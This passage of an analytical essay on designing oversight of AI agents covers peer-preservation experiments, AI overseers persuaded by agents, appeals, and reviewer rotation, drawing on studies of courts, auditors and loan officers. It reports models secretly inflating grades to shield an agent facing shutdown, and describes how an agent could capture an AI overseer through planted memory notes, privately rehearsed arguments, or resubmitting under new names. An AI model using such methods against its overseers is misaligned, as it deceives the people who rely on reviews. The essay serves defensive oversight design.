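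Another experiment in the replication suggests that loyalty among AI systems does not explain these results. It replaced the agent with a human employee whom the company would fire for a low score. Across the four models tested, the employee received about as much protection as the agent had. The models may have been reluctant to harm anyone they had worked with, or may have treated a good working relationship as a reason for leniency. The replication did not investigate the cause.

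The behaviour could also be an artefact of the scenarios, which put a shared history and a threat of shutdown next to a simple grading task. This may have led the model to act out a story about loyalty. However, in 99 per cent of the transcripts in which Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, its reasoning mentioned the conflict with its instructions and gave a justification for going ahead, so it had not simply overlooked them. Another AI model sorted these transcripts, so the figure depends partly on that model's judgement.

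Some models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, sometimes refused the task and objected that the shutdown was unethical. A company can deal with an open refusal by giving the case to someone else. A secretly inflated grade is worse because the company will believe the review is sound.

### How a passing influence could last

Suppose the payments agent tells the AI overseer that another service already checks refunds. The overseer accepts this, approves the change and saves a note that refund code needs no further check. It then reads this note before reviewing each later change to refunds. The agent doesn't have to repeat the argument, and the overseer has no reason to suspect the note, because it looks like a conclusion from its own earlier work. Anthropic described similar "momentum" in Mythos 5, which also relied on its own notes as if they settled the matter.

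The peer-preservation tests come closest to showing this. In one version, the model learned about its history with the other agent only from a stored summary that it retrieved before starting the task. A favourable summary made it more protective of that agent. The researchers wrote the summary themselves, so the tests show that a stored summary can influence a verdict, but not whether an agent can get one into an overseer's memory. The summary can also only have an effect if the overseer reads it. The smallest model in the replication, Qwen3.5-2B, checked its memory in only 46 per cent of runs until the researchers added a reminder.

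Training could make the influence harder to remove. Companies often improve a model by training it on its past mistakes, and a verdict that was later reversed looks like a mistake. In the example of 100 disputed rejections, the agent's full arguments led the overseer to reverse 48, 41 of them wrongly. If the company trains the overseer on all 48, about 85 per cent of the examples will train it to approve faulty work. The next version will reject fewer faulty changes, so the agent will have less need to argue.

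The agent could influence other feedback too. If the team that runs the agent rates the overseer after each review, a strict overseer may get poor ratings for being slow or unhelpful. Training on those ratings would favour leniency, much as training on users' approval taught models to manipulate users in Williams and colleagues' simulations. In those simulations, though, the trained model did the manipulating, whereas an overseer trained on an agent's reactions would be the one manipulated.

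None of these experiments tests whether an AI overseer stays lenient in later cases after an agent first persuades it. They show that models give way to objections, that a stored history affects the grades they give, and that training on approval can reward the wrong behaviour. These results make capture through memory or training plausible, but do not demonstrate it.

### Compared with human reviewers

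A company can delete an AI overseer's notes, restore last month's version or run the same case a thousand times, none of which it can do with the engineer. It can also measure the effect of an agent's explanations directly, because the overseer can review the same changes with and without them, while the engineer would remember any explanation already read. Suppose the overseer approves 400 of 500 changes when it sees only the code and test results, and 430 when it also reads the agent's summaries. Experts can then examine the changes whose verdict differed to find out whether the summaries supplied useful facts or merely made weak work look better.

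Tests before deployment also reveal more about AI overseers than about human ones. Copies of an AI overseer with the same instructions and no separate memories share the same tendencies, so a test of one copy applies to them all. People vary more, and a trial with ten human reviewers can easily miss the one person in 50 who is susceptible to an agent's methods.

The drawback is that all copies share the same weaknesses. In the earlier example of 50 reviewers, a single susceptible person added 18 approvals to a monthly total of 5,000. If all 50 were copies of an AI overseer with the same weakness, the agent could gain 900 approvals. The approval rate would rise from 80 to 98 per cent, which the company would surely notice. But an agent that exploited the weakness only for its few riskiest changes would barely affect the rate.

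An attacker with access to the same model as the overseer can also test thousands of explanations on a copy in private and submit only one that works. With human reviewers, an agent usually has to experiment on the people who will judge it, and any of them might report what it is doing.

Having several copies of the same AI overseer vote offers little protection. Five independent reviewers who each miss one fault in ten would miss fewer than one in a hundred by majority vote, but five copies with the same blind spot would still miss about one in ten. Different models may share blind spots too. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that mixing model families was not enough to make the judges' errors independent when they all used the same prompt.

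The test for capture also misses shared weaknesses if the fresh reviewer is another copy of the same overseer. A copy with an empty memory would reveal the effect of misleading notes. But it would have the same preference for AI-written text, the same tendency to give in to objections and any leniency from training, so it would approve the same bad work. To detect these weaknesses, the company needs human experts or cases with known answers. It also has to repeat the tests whenever the overseer's developer updates the model, because every copy may change at once.

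## Appeals against an overseer's decision

An agent whose work is rejected can appeal to an adjudicator, such as the senior engineer at the payments company. Every overseer sometimes rejects sound work, and the agent or the person who gave it the task may be able to show that the rejection was a mistake. But an appeal also gives the agent another chance to persuade someone, and this time it knows which objection it has to overcome.

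### Why refusals need a second hearing

In American disability insurance, a later decision often differs from the first. French and Song (2012) report in *The Effect of Disability Insurance Receipt on Labor Supply* that reviewers allow 39 per cent of claims at the first stage. People who are refused can eventually appeal to an administrative law judge at the Social Security Administration, and judges allowed 59 per cent of the claims that reached them in the sample.

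The first reviewers were not necessarily wrong each time. They settle the clearest cases, so the judges see mostly doubtful ones, about a year later, when the applicant's health may have changed. Even so, without appeals some people who qualify would probably never receive benefits, which are worth about $200,000 to a typical recipient over a lifetime.

In theory, appeals can also help sort good claims from bad. An appeal takes time and money, and a party that knows it was in the right has more reason to spend them. *Biased Judgments without Biased Judges* (Hübert, 2019) describes earlier models of the courts in which the decision to appeal is therefore a sign that the first judge made a mistake. But an AI agent can write an appeal in seconds and may contest every refusal, so the adjudicator learns little from the fact that it has appealed.

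The company could also spend the money on better first reviews, an alternative that *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"* raises for trial courts. If most successful appeals result from the same misunderstanding, the company should correct the overseer's instructions.

### Wrongful approvals have no loser

An agent whose faulty change passes review has no reason to appeal. Suppose the overseer judges 1,000 changes, 800 sound and 200 faulty. It approves 760 of the sound ones and 40 of the faulty ones, and rejects the other 200. The agent appeals every rejection, and the adjudicator decides nine cases in ten correctly.

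| | Sound changes refused | Faulty changes approved |
|---|---|---|
| After the first review | 40 | 40 |
| After appeals against refusals | 4 | 56 |

Appeals have reduced the total number of errors from 80 to 60, but they have also let through 16 more faulty changes, even though nobody manipulated the adjudicator. Appeals are therefore worthwhile only if a faulty approval does less than 2.25 times as much harm as a mistaken refusal. For payments software, it may well do far more harm than that.

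Some legal systems choose this imbalance. In American criminal law, as Rutz-Burri and McLean explain in *The Appeals Process*, the government can't appeal against a jury's acquittal, so most appeals come from people who were convicted. That is defensible if convicting an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one. But for a company that lets an agent change its payments code, approving a harmful change is usually worse than blocking a good one.

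One-sided appeals can also affect the first decision. In Hübert's model, a judge has no preference between the parties but dislikes having her decisions reversed, because a reversal takes up her time and embarrasses her. After she rules, the losing party decides how much effort to put into finding a mistake. A party with more resources is more likely to find one, so ruling against it is riskier for her. If she dislikes reversal enough, she favors the party with more resources in doubtful cases. She may also work less hard on a case, since an appeal might correct her mistakes.

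This result is mathematical, and Hübert does not measure how strongly real judges lean. The incentive would be even simpler for an overseer who faces appeals only from the agent. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a change is faulty. If she rejects it, there is a 40 per cent chance that she is wrong and the agent can prove it. If she approves it, nobody will appeal. If she wants to avoid reversals, she will approve the change even though she thinks it is probably faulty.

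### An auditor that hears a reply

In 2026, Rohit Krishnan tested whether an AI auditor keeps to its objection after the audited system has answered it. He describes the experiment in *Who Audits the Auditors?* on his blog, Strange Loop Canon. The experiment used 150 cases about purchasing, exceptions to access rules, and model cards, the documents in which developers disclose what an AI model can and can't do. In each case, an AI agent had some evidence for its decision but not enough to meet a policy requirement.

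The experiment had up to four steps:

1. The agent submitted its decision and the supporting evidence.
2. The auditor gave a first verdict in private.
3. In most versions, the agent then replied to the auditor.
4. The auditor gave its final verdict, and a scorer checked whether the reply had contained any new evidence that the policy allowed.

Krishnan counted a case as "persuasion-induced false compliance" if the auditor first found the decision suspicious or non-compliant, then accepted it, with or without reservations, even though the agent had supplied no new evidence.

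In one case, a model met the overall standard for release but did worse on support for small businesses. The policy treated such a weakness as important unless the developer had disclosed it or had an approved remedy. The auditor noticed the gap at once. The agent conceded that the record did not prove its strongest claim, but argued that it would be reasonable to certify the model with a disclosure and deal with the weakness in later tests. Krishnan calls this general pattern "caveat laundering", in which a missing requirement becomes a reservation that is then treated as permission.

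Without a reply from the agent, the auditor wrongly accepted none of 25 decisions. With a reply, the agent persuaded the auditor to wrongly accept 12 per cent. This fell to 4 per cent when Krishnan reminded the auditor to stay independent, to accept legitimate clarification, and not to treat confidence, urgency or a polished explanation as a substitute for evidence. The remaining failures were all in the model-card cases, especially where the auditor had the raw evidence and the agent could read the auditor's full reasoning.

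This small, single-author experiment has not been peer reviewed. If the true error rate without a reply were also 12 per cent, there would be about a 4 per cent chance of seeing no errors in 25 cases. The effect of the reminder is less certain. At most 125 cases included a reply, and if half of them had the reminder, the two rates would mean seven or eight failures against two or three, a difference that chance could easily produce. Krishnan also made every case borderline, so the rates would probably be lower across a company's ordinary work. Still, the direction of the result is believable, because Kim and Khashabi also found that AI judges give way to replies.

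Given the pattern of the remaining failures, the company has to decide how much of the auditor's reasoning to show the agent. An agent that reads all of it can aim its reply at exactly what the auditor doubts, but an agent that doesn't know why its work failed can't correct an honest mistake. The company could tell the agent which requirement it has not met and keep the rest of the reasoning private.

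### Trying again

An agent that loses one appeal may file another. If each hearing has the same chance p of wrongly ending in approval, and the hearings are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful approval in n hearings is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Each hearing ends in a correct refusal with probability 1 − p, so all n hearings do with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Otherwise, the agent succeeds. The table uses Krishnan's two rates.

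| Hearings | p = 0.12 | p = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 4% |
| 2 | 23% | 8% |
| 5 | 47% | 18% |
| 10 | 72% | 34% |

To keep the risk over five hearings below 10 per cent, the company would need an adjudicator that wrongly gives way in only about 2 per cent of hearings.

Independence is a strong assumption, and without it the risk can be higher or lower. Suppose the same AI adjudicator hears all five appeals, and is always persuaded in the 12 per cent of cases that contain a certain weakness but never in the others. The risk after five hearings is then still 12 per cent. Using a different AI adjudicator for each hearing may not help much, because AI agents that look separate may share a model and its errors, as Törnberg (2026) warns in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*.

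But the agent may also learn from each refusal. If its chance of success rises by three percentage points at each hearing, from 12 per cent at the first to 24 per cent at the fifth, its chance of succeeding at least once is about 63 per cent. Krishnan's experiment allowed only one reply per case, so it can't show which of these patterns is more realistic.

People who are refused disability insurance often get it if they keep trying. French and Song found that half of the people refused by a judge received benefits within five years, and over 60 per cent within ten, through further appeals or new applications. These later approvals may have been correct, since people's health gets worse and the rules are more generous to some older workers. French and Song also found that borderline applicants refused by strict judges were slightly more likely than others to get benefits later, so a strict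 judge may often delay benefits rather than prevent them.

Disability applicants give up a lot when they keep appealing, because they generally can't work during an appeal. French and Song estimate that refused applicants would be 35 percentage points more likely to work if they had no right to appeal. An AI agent gives up almost nothing by filing again, so a company should expect agents to appeal more persistently than people do.

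### Parties that come back

In 1974 the legal scholar Marc Galanter published an article on why the "haves" tend to come out ahead in court. He distinguished between "one-shotters", who seldom go to court, and "repeat players", who bring or defend many similar cases. In *Afterword*, Galanter explains that he wanted to understand litigation by looking first at the parties and their relation to the courts, and then at the rules. In *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?*, Grossman, Macaulay and Kritzer call the 1974 article perhaps the most influential in its field.

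The effect of experience is hard to separate from that of money. *To Have and Have Not*, a study of historical civil court records, found that repeat players tended to be wealthier than other litigants. They may also bring better cases.

*Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2025) avoids part of this problem because the researchers could observe a random step in choosing the decision-maker. They studied about 5,000 disputes between American consumers and financial advisers from 1998 to 2019. Arbitrators, private decision-makers paid for each case, settled these disputes outside court. The body that runs the system draws up a random list of arbitrators for each case, and both sides can strike some of the names.

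Arbitrators who tended to favour the industry were 50 per cent more likely to be chosen than those who tended to favour consumers. If both sides had known the arbitrators equally well, each would have struck those who favoured the other, leaving a moderate one. But the firms were better at striking arbitrators they disliked, and some reportedly keep private rankings. The firms' advantage grew with experience and shrank when the consumer hired a lawyer who specialised in arbitration.

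The choice of arbitrator makes a large difference to the award. An arbitrator who was one standard deviation more favourable to the industry awarded 14 percentage points less of the amount claimed, or $33,600 less on the median claim of $240,000.

Egan and colleagues then built a model of how arbitrators respond. Arbitrators earn money only when the parties select them, and consumers can't tell which ones are biased, so every arbitrator has a reason to become slightly friendlier to firms. According to the model, choosing arbitrators without input from either side would raise the average award by $60,000. About 60 per cent of this comes from firms' skill at striking names and 40 per cent from the whole pool's bias towards firms. A well-informed consumer could overcome the firms' advantage in striking names, but not the bias of the pool. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions, whereas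 the 50 per cent figure comes directly from the records.

An AI agent could be an extreme repeat player, because the team that runs it can keep every verdict and appeal and track which arguments worked on each adjudicator. A customer who appeals once against an AI system's refusal has no such record. A company's internal review process may be worse than arbitration in one respect, because when an agent appeals to a senior engineer, there may be no opposing party.

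### A judge who took the cases himself

David Daugherty, an administrative law judge in Huntington, West Virginia, decided disability appeals for the Social Security Administration. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Social Security Administrative Law Judge Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*, in 2004 he began looking for pending cases handled by Eric Conn, a Kentucky lawyer who represented applicants, and reassigning them to himself. Each month he told Conn which cases he planned to decide next and asked him for medical documents to support an award. He awarded benefits to all of Conn's clients, sometimes without a hearing.

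Conn paid Daugherty about $8,000 a month in cash until around April 2011. Daugherty received more than $609,000 for deciding about 3,149 cases, and the scheme committed the government to over $550 million in lifetime benefits. He pleaded guilty in 2017 to two counts of receiving illegal gratuities and was sentenced to four years in prison.

Daugherty knew that he was taking money, so this was collusion rather than sincere capture. Conn paid him only about $193 per case, roughly a thousandth of the $175,000 or so in benefits that each case was worth. Most of the benefits went to the applicants, but even a small share would have given Conn plenty to pay with.

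The usual safeguards failed. Judges are supposed to receive cases in rotation, but Daugherty reassigned the cases to himself. He approved all of them, so there was no losing party to appeal. The Social Security Administration (2015) dates its present system of quality reviews to 2010, about six years after the scheme began.

Someone who counted cases by lawyer could have noticed the pattern. *Statement of Debra Bice* (Bice, 2013) puts the agency's caseload at over 800,000 a year for about 1,500 judges, or roughly 530 each. Daugherty had about 450 cases a year from Conn alone, close to an average judge's entire workload.

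Correcting the decisions so late hurt people who had not taken part in the scheme. In July 2024, NOSSCR's *Advocacy Update* reported that many of Conn's former clients were still fighting over their cases. Some may have qualified for benefits all along.

### When an adjudicator should reverse

Krishnan suggests that once an auditor has found a requirement unmet, it should approve only if the agent supplies admissible evidence that meets the requirement, or if the auditor explicitly withdraws the requirement and explains why. A company could apply the same rule to its adjudicator. The rule would have to count approval with reservations as approval, or the agent could avoid the rule by asking for that instead.

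He raises the main objection himself, which is that a sound argument may contain no new evidence. People often change their minds, with good reason, when someone analyses the same facts differently. The rule also requires the company to foresee what each decision will depend on, which removes much of the benefit of having an AI auditor that can exercise judgement.

Suppose the overseer rejects a change because nothing shows that the software will still check refunds. The agent replies that the check it deleted could never run, since no other part of the program used it. The agent is right, although this is not new evidence because the code was already in the record. The overseer should still keep the requirement, because refunds need a check.

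The company could add another ground for reversal to cover such cases. The adjudicator would write the agent's argument as a specific claim about the record, such as "no other part of the program calls this function", and a reviewer who has not read the appeal would test it. This works well for facts about code and less well for questions of judgement, such as whether a weakness is serious enough to delay a release. Krishnan's remaining failures involved such questions, so a person with authority over the policy should decide them.

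The strict version may still be worthwhile. Suppose that 90 of 100 appeals are unsound, and that four of the ten sound ones rely only on evidence already in the record. At Krishnan's rate of 12 per cent, an adjudicator without the rule would wrongly approve about 11 changes. An adjudicator that followed the rule faithfully would avoid those 11 mistakes but refuse four sound changes. The extra ground for reversal would allow it to approve some of those four.

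Withdrawing a requirement needs its own safeguard, since an agent could otherwise weaken the policy by persuading adjudicators to drop requirements one case at a time. If the adjudicator drops a requirement for one change, the company should either drop it for all similar changes or restore it. The policy's owner would then notice the decision.

### How many appeals to allow

Limiting repeat appeals reduces n in the formula, but it also denies another hearing to agents that are right. Suppose an adjudicator recognises a sound argument 70 per cent of the time and wrongly accepts an unsound one 12 per cent of the time. With ten sound appeals and 90 unsound ones, the first hearing approves seven sound changes and about 11 faulty ones. Rehearing the refused appeals would add about two sound changes and nine or ten faulty ones. If half of the 100 appeals were sound, the second hearing would add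 about ten sound changes and five faulty ones. The company therefore needs to know how often appeals have merit before it sets a limit.

A sensible starting point would be to allow one appeal per objection, and another only if the agent has new evidence or has changed the work. The agent then could not retry a sound argument that the adjudicator failed to understand, so the company could let the person who assigned the task request one more hearing. That person has limited time and would probably do so only when it seemed worthwhile, so the request would provide some evidence that the objection has merit, which is lost when agents can appeal with little effort.

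Agents may get around a limit on appeals by submitting the same change under a new name. Törnberg notes that operators can copy agents, replace them or run them under changing identities, which makes obligations hard to enforce. The company should therefore count appeals per objection and per team running the agent. It could also give each team a fixed number of appeals a month and restore an appeal to the team's allowance if it succeeds. Törnberg proposes a related system for scientific journals run by AI agents, in which operators earn credits by reviewing and spend them when they submit work.

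### Appeals against approvals

Someone other than the agent has to contest wrongful approvals. In American disability cases, the Appeals Council, which sits above the judges, can review a decision that nobody has appealed. According to the Social Security Administration (2016), it examines a random sample of favourable and unfavourable decisions, and cases with features that suggest an error is more likely. It must start a review within 60 days of the decision.

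Closer supervision may have made the judges stricter. Hoynes, Maestas and Strand (2024) studied decisions from 2007 to 2015, when the agency was introducing reforms to make its judges more consistent, and reported that the share of appeals allowed fell by 22 percentage points. Some of the people refused may have deserved benefits, so the lower rate does not prove that decisions improved.

The payments company could ask a second reviewer to challenge approvals that look doubtful, and have an adjudicator rule on each challenge. In the earlier example, the overseer approved 800 changes, 40 of them faulty. Sending all 800 to an adjudicator who is right nine times in ten would catch 36 faulty changes but wrongly block 76 sound ones. If the second reviewer instead challenged 100 approvals that included 30 of the faulty ones, the adjudicator would catch 27 and wrongly block seven. An overseer who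 dislikes reversals would also have less reason to approve doubtful work, because approvals could now be reversed too.

The challenger should be able to argue from evidence already in the record, on the same terms as the agent. If only new evidence counted, an approval based on a plain misreading of the test results could never be corrected. The company also needs a deadline for challenges and a way to undo changes that are already in use.

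### Who hears the appeal

Neither the agent nor the team that runs it should choose the adjudicator, and the adjudicator should not be able to choose the agent's cases. Letting both sides choose the adjudicator can work if they are equally well informed. Egan and colleagues cite earlier research on disputes between unions and employers, where arbitrators were largely interchangeable because each side removed those who favoured the other. But in a company's review process, the agent's team seldom faces an opponent who knows the adjudicators as well as it does.

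Paying adjudicators more could worsen their bias. In Egan and colleagues' model, doubling arbitrators' pay would reduce the average award to consumers by $45,000, because arbitrators would compete harder for the firms' approval. Egan and colleagues suggest that weaker incentives, perhaps with a flat wage, could reduce the bias. Likewise, the vendor of an AI adjudicator should not earn more when the agent's team sends it more cases.

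An agent may object that its argument is sound but only a specialist can understand it. The company can address this by choosing at random from adjudicators who know the relevant part of the software, as long as the agent's team does not decide who counts as a specialist. An AI adjudicator should run on a different model from the overseer whose decision it reviews. Otherwise, it could reject a sound argument for the same bad reason the overseer did.

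## Assigning and rotating reviewers

A company has to decide who picks and pays an agent's reviewer, and how long the reviewer stays with that agent. A team that can't choose who hears its agent's appeals may still be able to choose who reviews the agent's work. An auditor who needs a client's fee has a reason to be lenient from the first day, however short her contract. A reviewer whom the company picks and pays has no such reason, but if she stays with one agent for years, habit and friendship can change how she reviews.

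### Auditors picked and paid by polluters

Strong evidence on the first decision comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 its High Court began requiring factories likely to pollute heavily to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid a private audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollution, and sent its report to the factory and the state regulator. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

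These safeguards did not work well. Factories could buy an audit for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300), less than it cost to take the readings, so some auditors probably took none. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Their experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half of them, chosen at random, kept the old system. The rest had a new one with four parts:

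- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

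Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some factories that were under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these factories were within the legal limit for soot and dust, but 59 per cent of the repeated readings were above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' soot and dust readings were just under the limit, where they showed compliance without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

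Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report false compliance. They were still not entirely honest, since 39 per cent of their soot and dust readings fell just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent of repeat readings.

Factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system, mostly because the dirtiest ones had released less into the water. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations, since it seldom threatened to close a factory or cut off its power for a small excess, but did so more than 70 per cent of the time when a reading was over ten times the limit. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of the difference. With the highest readings capped, the reduction is between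 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The old system already rotated audit firms every three years, yet its reports were unreliable. A factory that had to drop one lenient firm could hire another, and a firm known for leniency could find new clients. Reports might have been worse without rotation, but it wasn't enough while factories chose the next auditor.

### What the experiment can separate

Duflo and colleagues introduced all the parts of the new system together, so they can't say how much each contributed. The sample was too small to test the parts separately, and some would probably fail alone. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with repeated readings. Without repeated readings, auditors could keep the higher fee and continue to invent data.

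The experiment rules out the explanation that the new system simply attracted more honest auditors. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at factories under the new system. The same comparison makes it unlikely that auditors improved just because they had more money, since a firm could have spent the extra income on any of its audits.

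The evidence that the accuracy bonus had a separate effect is weaker. Reported pollution had been falling under the new system, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began. But every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time, so another change made then could have caused the jump.

The experiment did not compare short pairings with long ones, so it provides no evidence about how long an auditor should stay with a client. Duflo and colleagues suggest that appointments of more than a year may be better where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books.

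The payments company could copy the first two parts of the Gujarat experiment fairly easily. The security department would pay a flat rate for reviews, and software would assign each change at random to a qualified reviewer. These steps matter most if outside vendors supply the reviewers, because vendors depend on fees much as Gujarat's auditors did. The engineer earns nothing extra from the agent's team, so the experiment is a poor guide to how much the steps would affect her reviews.

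Random assignment also makes lenient reviewers easier to find. If one reviewer approves far more changes than her colleagues, easier work is unlikely to explain the gap. When the agent's team assigns the work, the same gap could mean either that she is lenient or that the team sends her its best changes.

### Changing partners in a bribery game

Tirole believed that long relationships help a supervisor and an agent collude, but he did not measure the effect of breaking them up. *Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999) measured that effect in a laboratory at the University of Bonn, after the German government announced plans to rotate officials in sensitive posts. One player in each pair represented a firm and the other an official, but the instructions never mentioned bribery.

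The game had 30 rounds. In each round, the firm could offer the official up to nine units of the game's currency, and the official received three times the amount if she accepted. She then made either an honest decision or a corrupt one. The corrupt decision gave the firm 20 units more than the honest one, cost the official six, and took three from each of the 16 other players in the room. Each accepted bribe carried a 0.3 per cent chance that both players would lose everything they had earned.

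| | Same pairs throughout | New random pairs each round |
|---|---|---|
| Average bribe offered (units) | 2.93 | 1.65 |
| Rounds with a corrupt decision | 43.3% | 14.3% |

When firms and officials stayed in fixed pairs, a firm could reward a corrupt decision by paying the official more in the next round, and firms often did. Under rotation, that payment would have gone to a different official. Officials who received bribes also returned the favour less often under rotation. Some still did, even though they could expect nothing more from the firm, so rotation did not eliminate corruption.

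In later experiments, rotation reduced corruption among officials but had mixed effects on firms. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) found that both Chinese and German officials reciprocated bribes less often when paired with strangers, and that German firms offered fewer and smaller bribes. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) studied officials who had committed themselves to reciprocating bribes. Rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer corrupt decisions.

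All these players knew they were making a deal, so the results apply to collusion rather than sincere capture. Abbink also took his figures for fixed pairs from an earlier experiment with the same game, which is less reliable than assigning players to the two versions at random. Rotation in a company would also require each new reviewer to learn the software, but the game had no such drawback because players didn't need to learn a job.

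### Loan officers who expect a successor

Rotation can also work before anyone moves. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) studied a multinational bank in Argentina that normally moved its loan officers to new borrowers after three years. Each officer managed loans to companies and rated each company's risk from 1 to 5 every month. A poor rating could suggest that the officer had managed the loan badly, so she had a reason to hide bad news.

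The researchers compared her ratings with those that other banks gave the same companies. During the first two years her ratings became more optimistic and less informative. After allowing for the other banks' ratings, companies rated 2 were no more likely to default than companies rated 1 by the end of the second year. By the end of the third year, when a move was imminent, they were 28 percentage points more likely to default.

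The ratings improved even where the officer stayed, so the prospect of a successor seems to have been enough to improve them. Computer-generated ratings based on the companies' accounts and repayment records showed no such pattern, so the companies themselves probably had not changed in the third year.

The effect of bad news on officers' careers helps to explain their behaviour. An officer who downgraded a company in the third year later managed about 15 per cent fewer companies. If her successor exposed the bad news instead, the reduction was two to four times as large. The successor did not suffer this loss for bad news reported in the first six months, because it did not reflect on her own work.

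The officers seem to have hidden what they knew, since an officer who believed in a company would have little reason to lower its rating as her departure approached. Some may instead have reexamined the companies more carefully, and a captured reviewer might also recheck her work if she expected a colleague to read her files. But a fully convinced reviewer has nothing to hide, so rotation can help only after her successor takes over and disagrees.

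### When the successor can't check

Rotation had the opposite effect at a state-owned bank in India. *Costs of Job Rotation* (Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri, 2020) examined one-year loans to farmers, most of whom had no accounts or tax records. Loan officers had to judge whether a farmer was honest and could get help from friends and relatives in a bad year, and they left little on file that anyone could verify later.

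The bank moved its loan officers after about three years, so each could predict which loans would fall due after she left. Loans made in the last six months of an expected posting were 10 per cent more likely to default than earlier ones, rising to 18 per cent for the last three months and 22 per cent for the last month. When such a loan failed, the bank couldn't tell whether the first officer had chosen the borrower badly or her successor had neglected to collect the money, so neither had much reason to try hard.

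Loans that were due to pass to a new officer but didn't, because the original officer stayed longer than planned, also did worse, so a new officer's need to learn the job doesn't fully explain the poor results. Officers seem to have taken less care when making loans they expected to hand over.

Where the bank did have a reliable record, officers behaved more like those in Argentina. Any successor could see a farmer's past default on file, and officers near the end of a posting were less likely to lend to farmers who had defaulted.

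Bhowal and colleagues conclude that rotation improves work when a successor can verify what her predecessor did, and harms it when she can't. Code review could fit either case, because the code and test results remain on file, but a simple approval doesn't show whether the engineer read the change for an hour or ten seconds. The company could ask her to record which tests she ran and why she accepted any weakness. It could then have her successor re-examine some of her recent approvals, without blaming the successor for any faults that turn up.

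### Changing the person but not the firm

Studies of returning auditors suggest that company audits have a similar problem. The United States responded by rotating people within the audit firm. Hertzberg and colleagues note that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the partners who lead audits of listed companies to rotate, and that France, Germany and Italy also introduced compulsory partner rotation. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator, also supported compulsory rotation of the audit firms, but Duflo and colleagues report that the 2002 act did not include it.

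A new audit partner brings a new perspective and has no friendship with the client's managers, but still works for a firm that wants to keep the client. Replacing the firm as well ends that firm's interest in keeping the client, though the new firm must learn the client's business from the beginning. If the client chooses the new firm, it can still look for a lenient one, as factories did in Gujarat.

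### How long a reviewer should stay

A simple model shows how a company could weigh a reviewer's inexperience against the risk of capture. All its numbers are invented. Suppose that after t months with one agent, a reviewer's error rate is

0.20·exp(−t/2) + 0.01·t

The first term is inexperience. A new reviewer gets 20 per cent of decisions wrong, and this part shrinks by about 39 per cent each month as she learns the agent's work. The second term is capture, which adds one percentage point a month. If the company replaces her after T months with someone equally inexperienced, the average error rate over each posting is

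0.4·(1 − exp(−T/2))/T + 0.005·T

The first part falls as T grows, because the cost of learning is spread over more months, while the second part rises.

| Length of posting (months) | Average error |
|---|---|
| 3 | 11.9% |
| 6 | 9.3% |
| 9 | 8.9% |
| 12 | 9.3% |
| 18 | 11.2% |
| 24 | 13.7% |

The best length for a posting is about 8.6 months. The reviewer makes the fewest errors about 4.6 months in, but if the company replaced her then, it would have to deal with newcomers' mistakes more often. It should keep her until her current error rate has risen to the average for her whole posting, which happens at 8.6 months, when both are 8.9 per cent.

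The next table changes one number at a time. The learning time is the 2 in exp(−t/2), and a larger value means slower learning.

| Change to the model | Best posting (months) | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 8.9% |
| Capture adds 2 points a month | 5.5 | 12.3% |
| Capture adds 0.5 points a month | 12.6 | 6.3% |
| Newcomers start at 40% error | 12.6 | 12.6% |
| Newcomers start at 10% error | 5.5 | 6.2% |
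| Learning time of 4 months | 11.0 | 12.3% |
| Learning time of 1 month | 6.3 | 6.3% |

Shorter postings make sense when agents capture reviewers faster or when new reviewers are better prepared. If the company trains new reviewers well enough to halve their initial errors, it can rotate reviewers every five or six months and they will still make fewer mistakes than before.

The average error changes by less than half a percentage point between postings of 6 and 12 months, so the company doesn't need to know the best length exactly. It can make rotation less predictable by drawing the length of each posting at random from that range, which gives an average error of about 9.0 per cent. The reviewer then knows for months that a successor could arrive soon, so she can't easily save careless approvals for her last few weeks.

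The model assumes that a new reviewer starts with neither the knowledge nor the bias of her predecessor, but handover notes can pass on both. The model also leaves out the effects of expecting a successor, which appeared in the two banks. Nobody has measured how fast capture by an AI agent adds errors, or whether capture grows steadily. A company would have to estimate both for itself by having fresh experts check some of its reviewers' decisions.

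### Replacing an AI overseer

An AI overseer that keeps no notes starts every case afresh, so nothing in the model supports replacing it after nine months or any other period. If it does keep notes, the company can clear them often and lose little, as long as the useful knowledge is in a written policy that people have checked and each new instance can read.

A fresh instance still has the weaknesses that all copies of a model share. Suppose a company requires two reviewers to approve each change, and a certain kind of argument sways each of them in 10 per cent of cases. The argument sways both in 1 per cent of cases (0.1 × 0.1) if their failures are independent, but in up to 10 per cent if they are copies of the same model.

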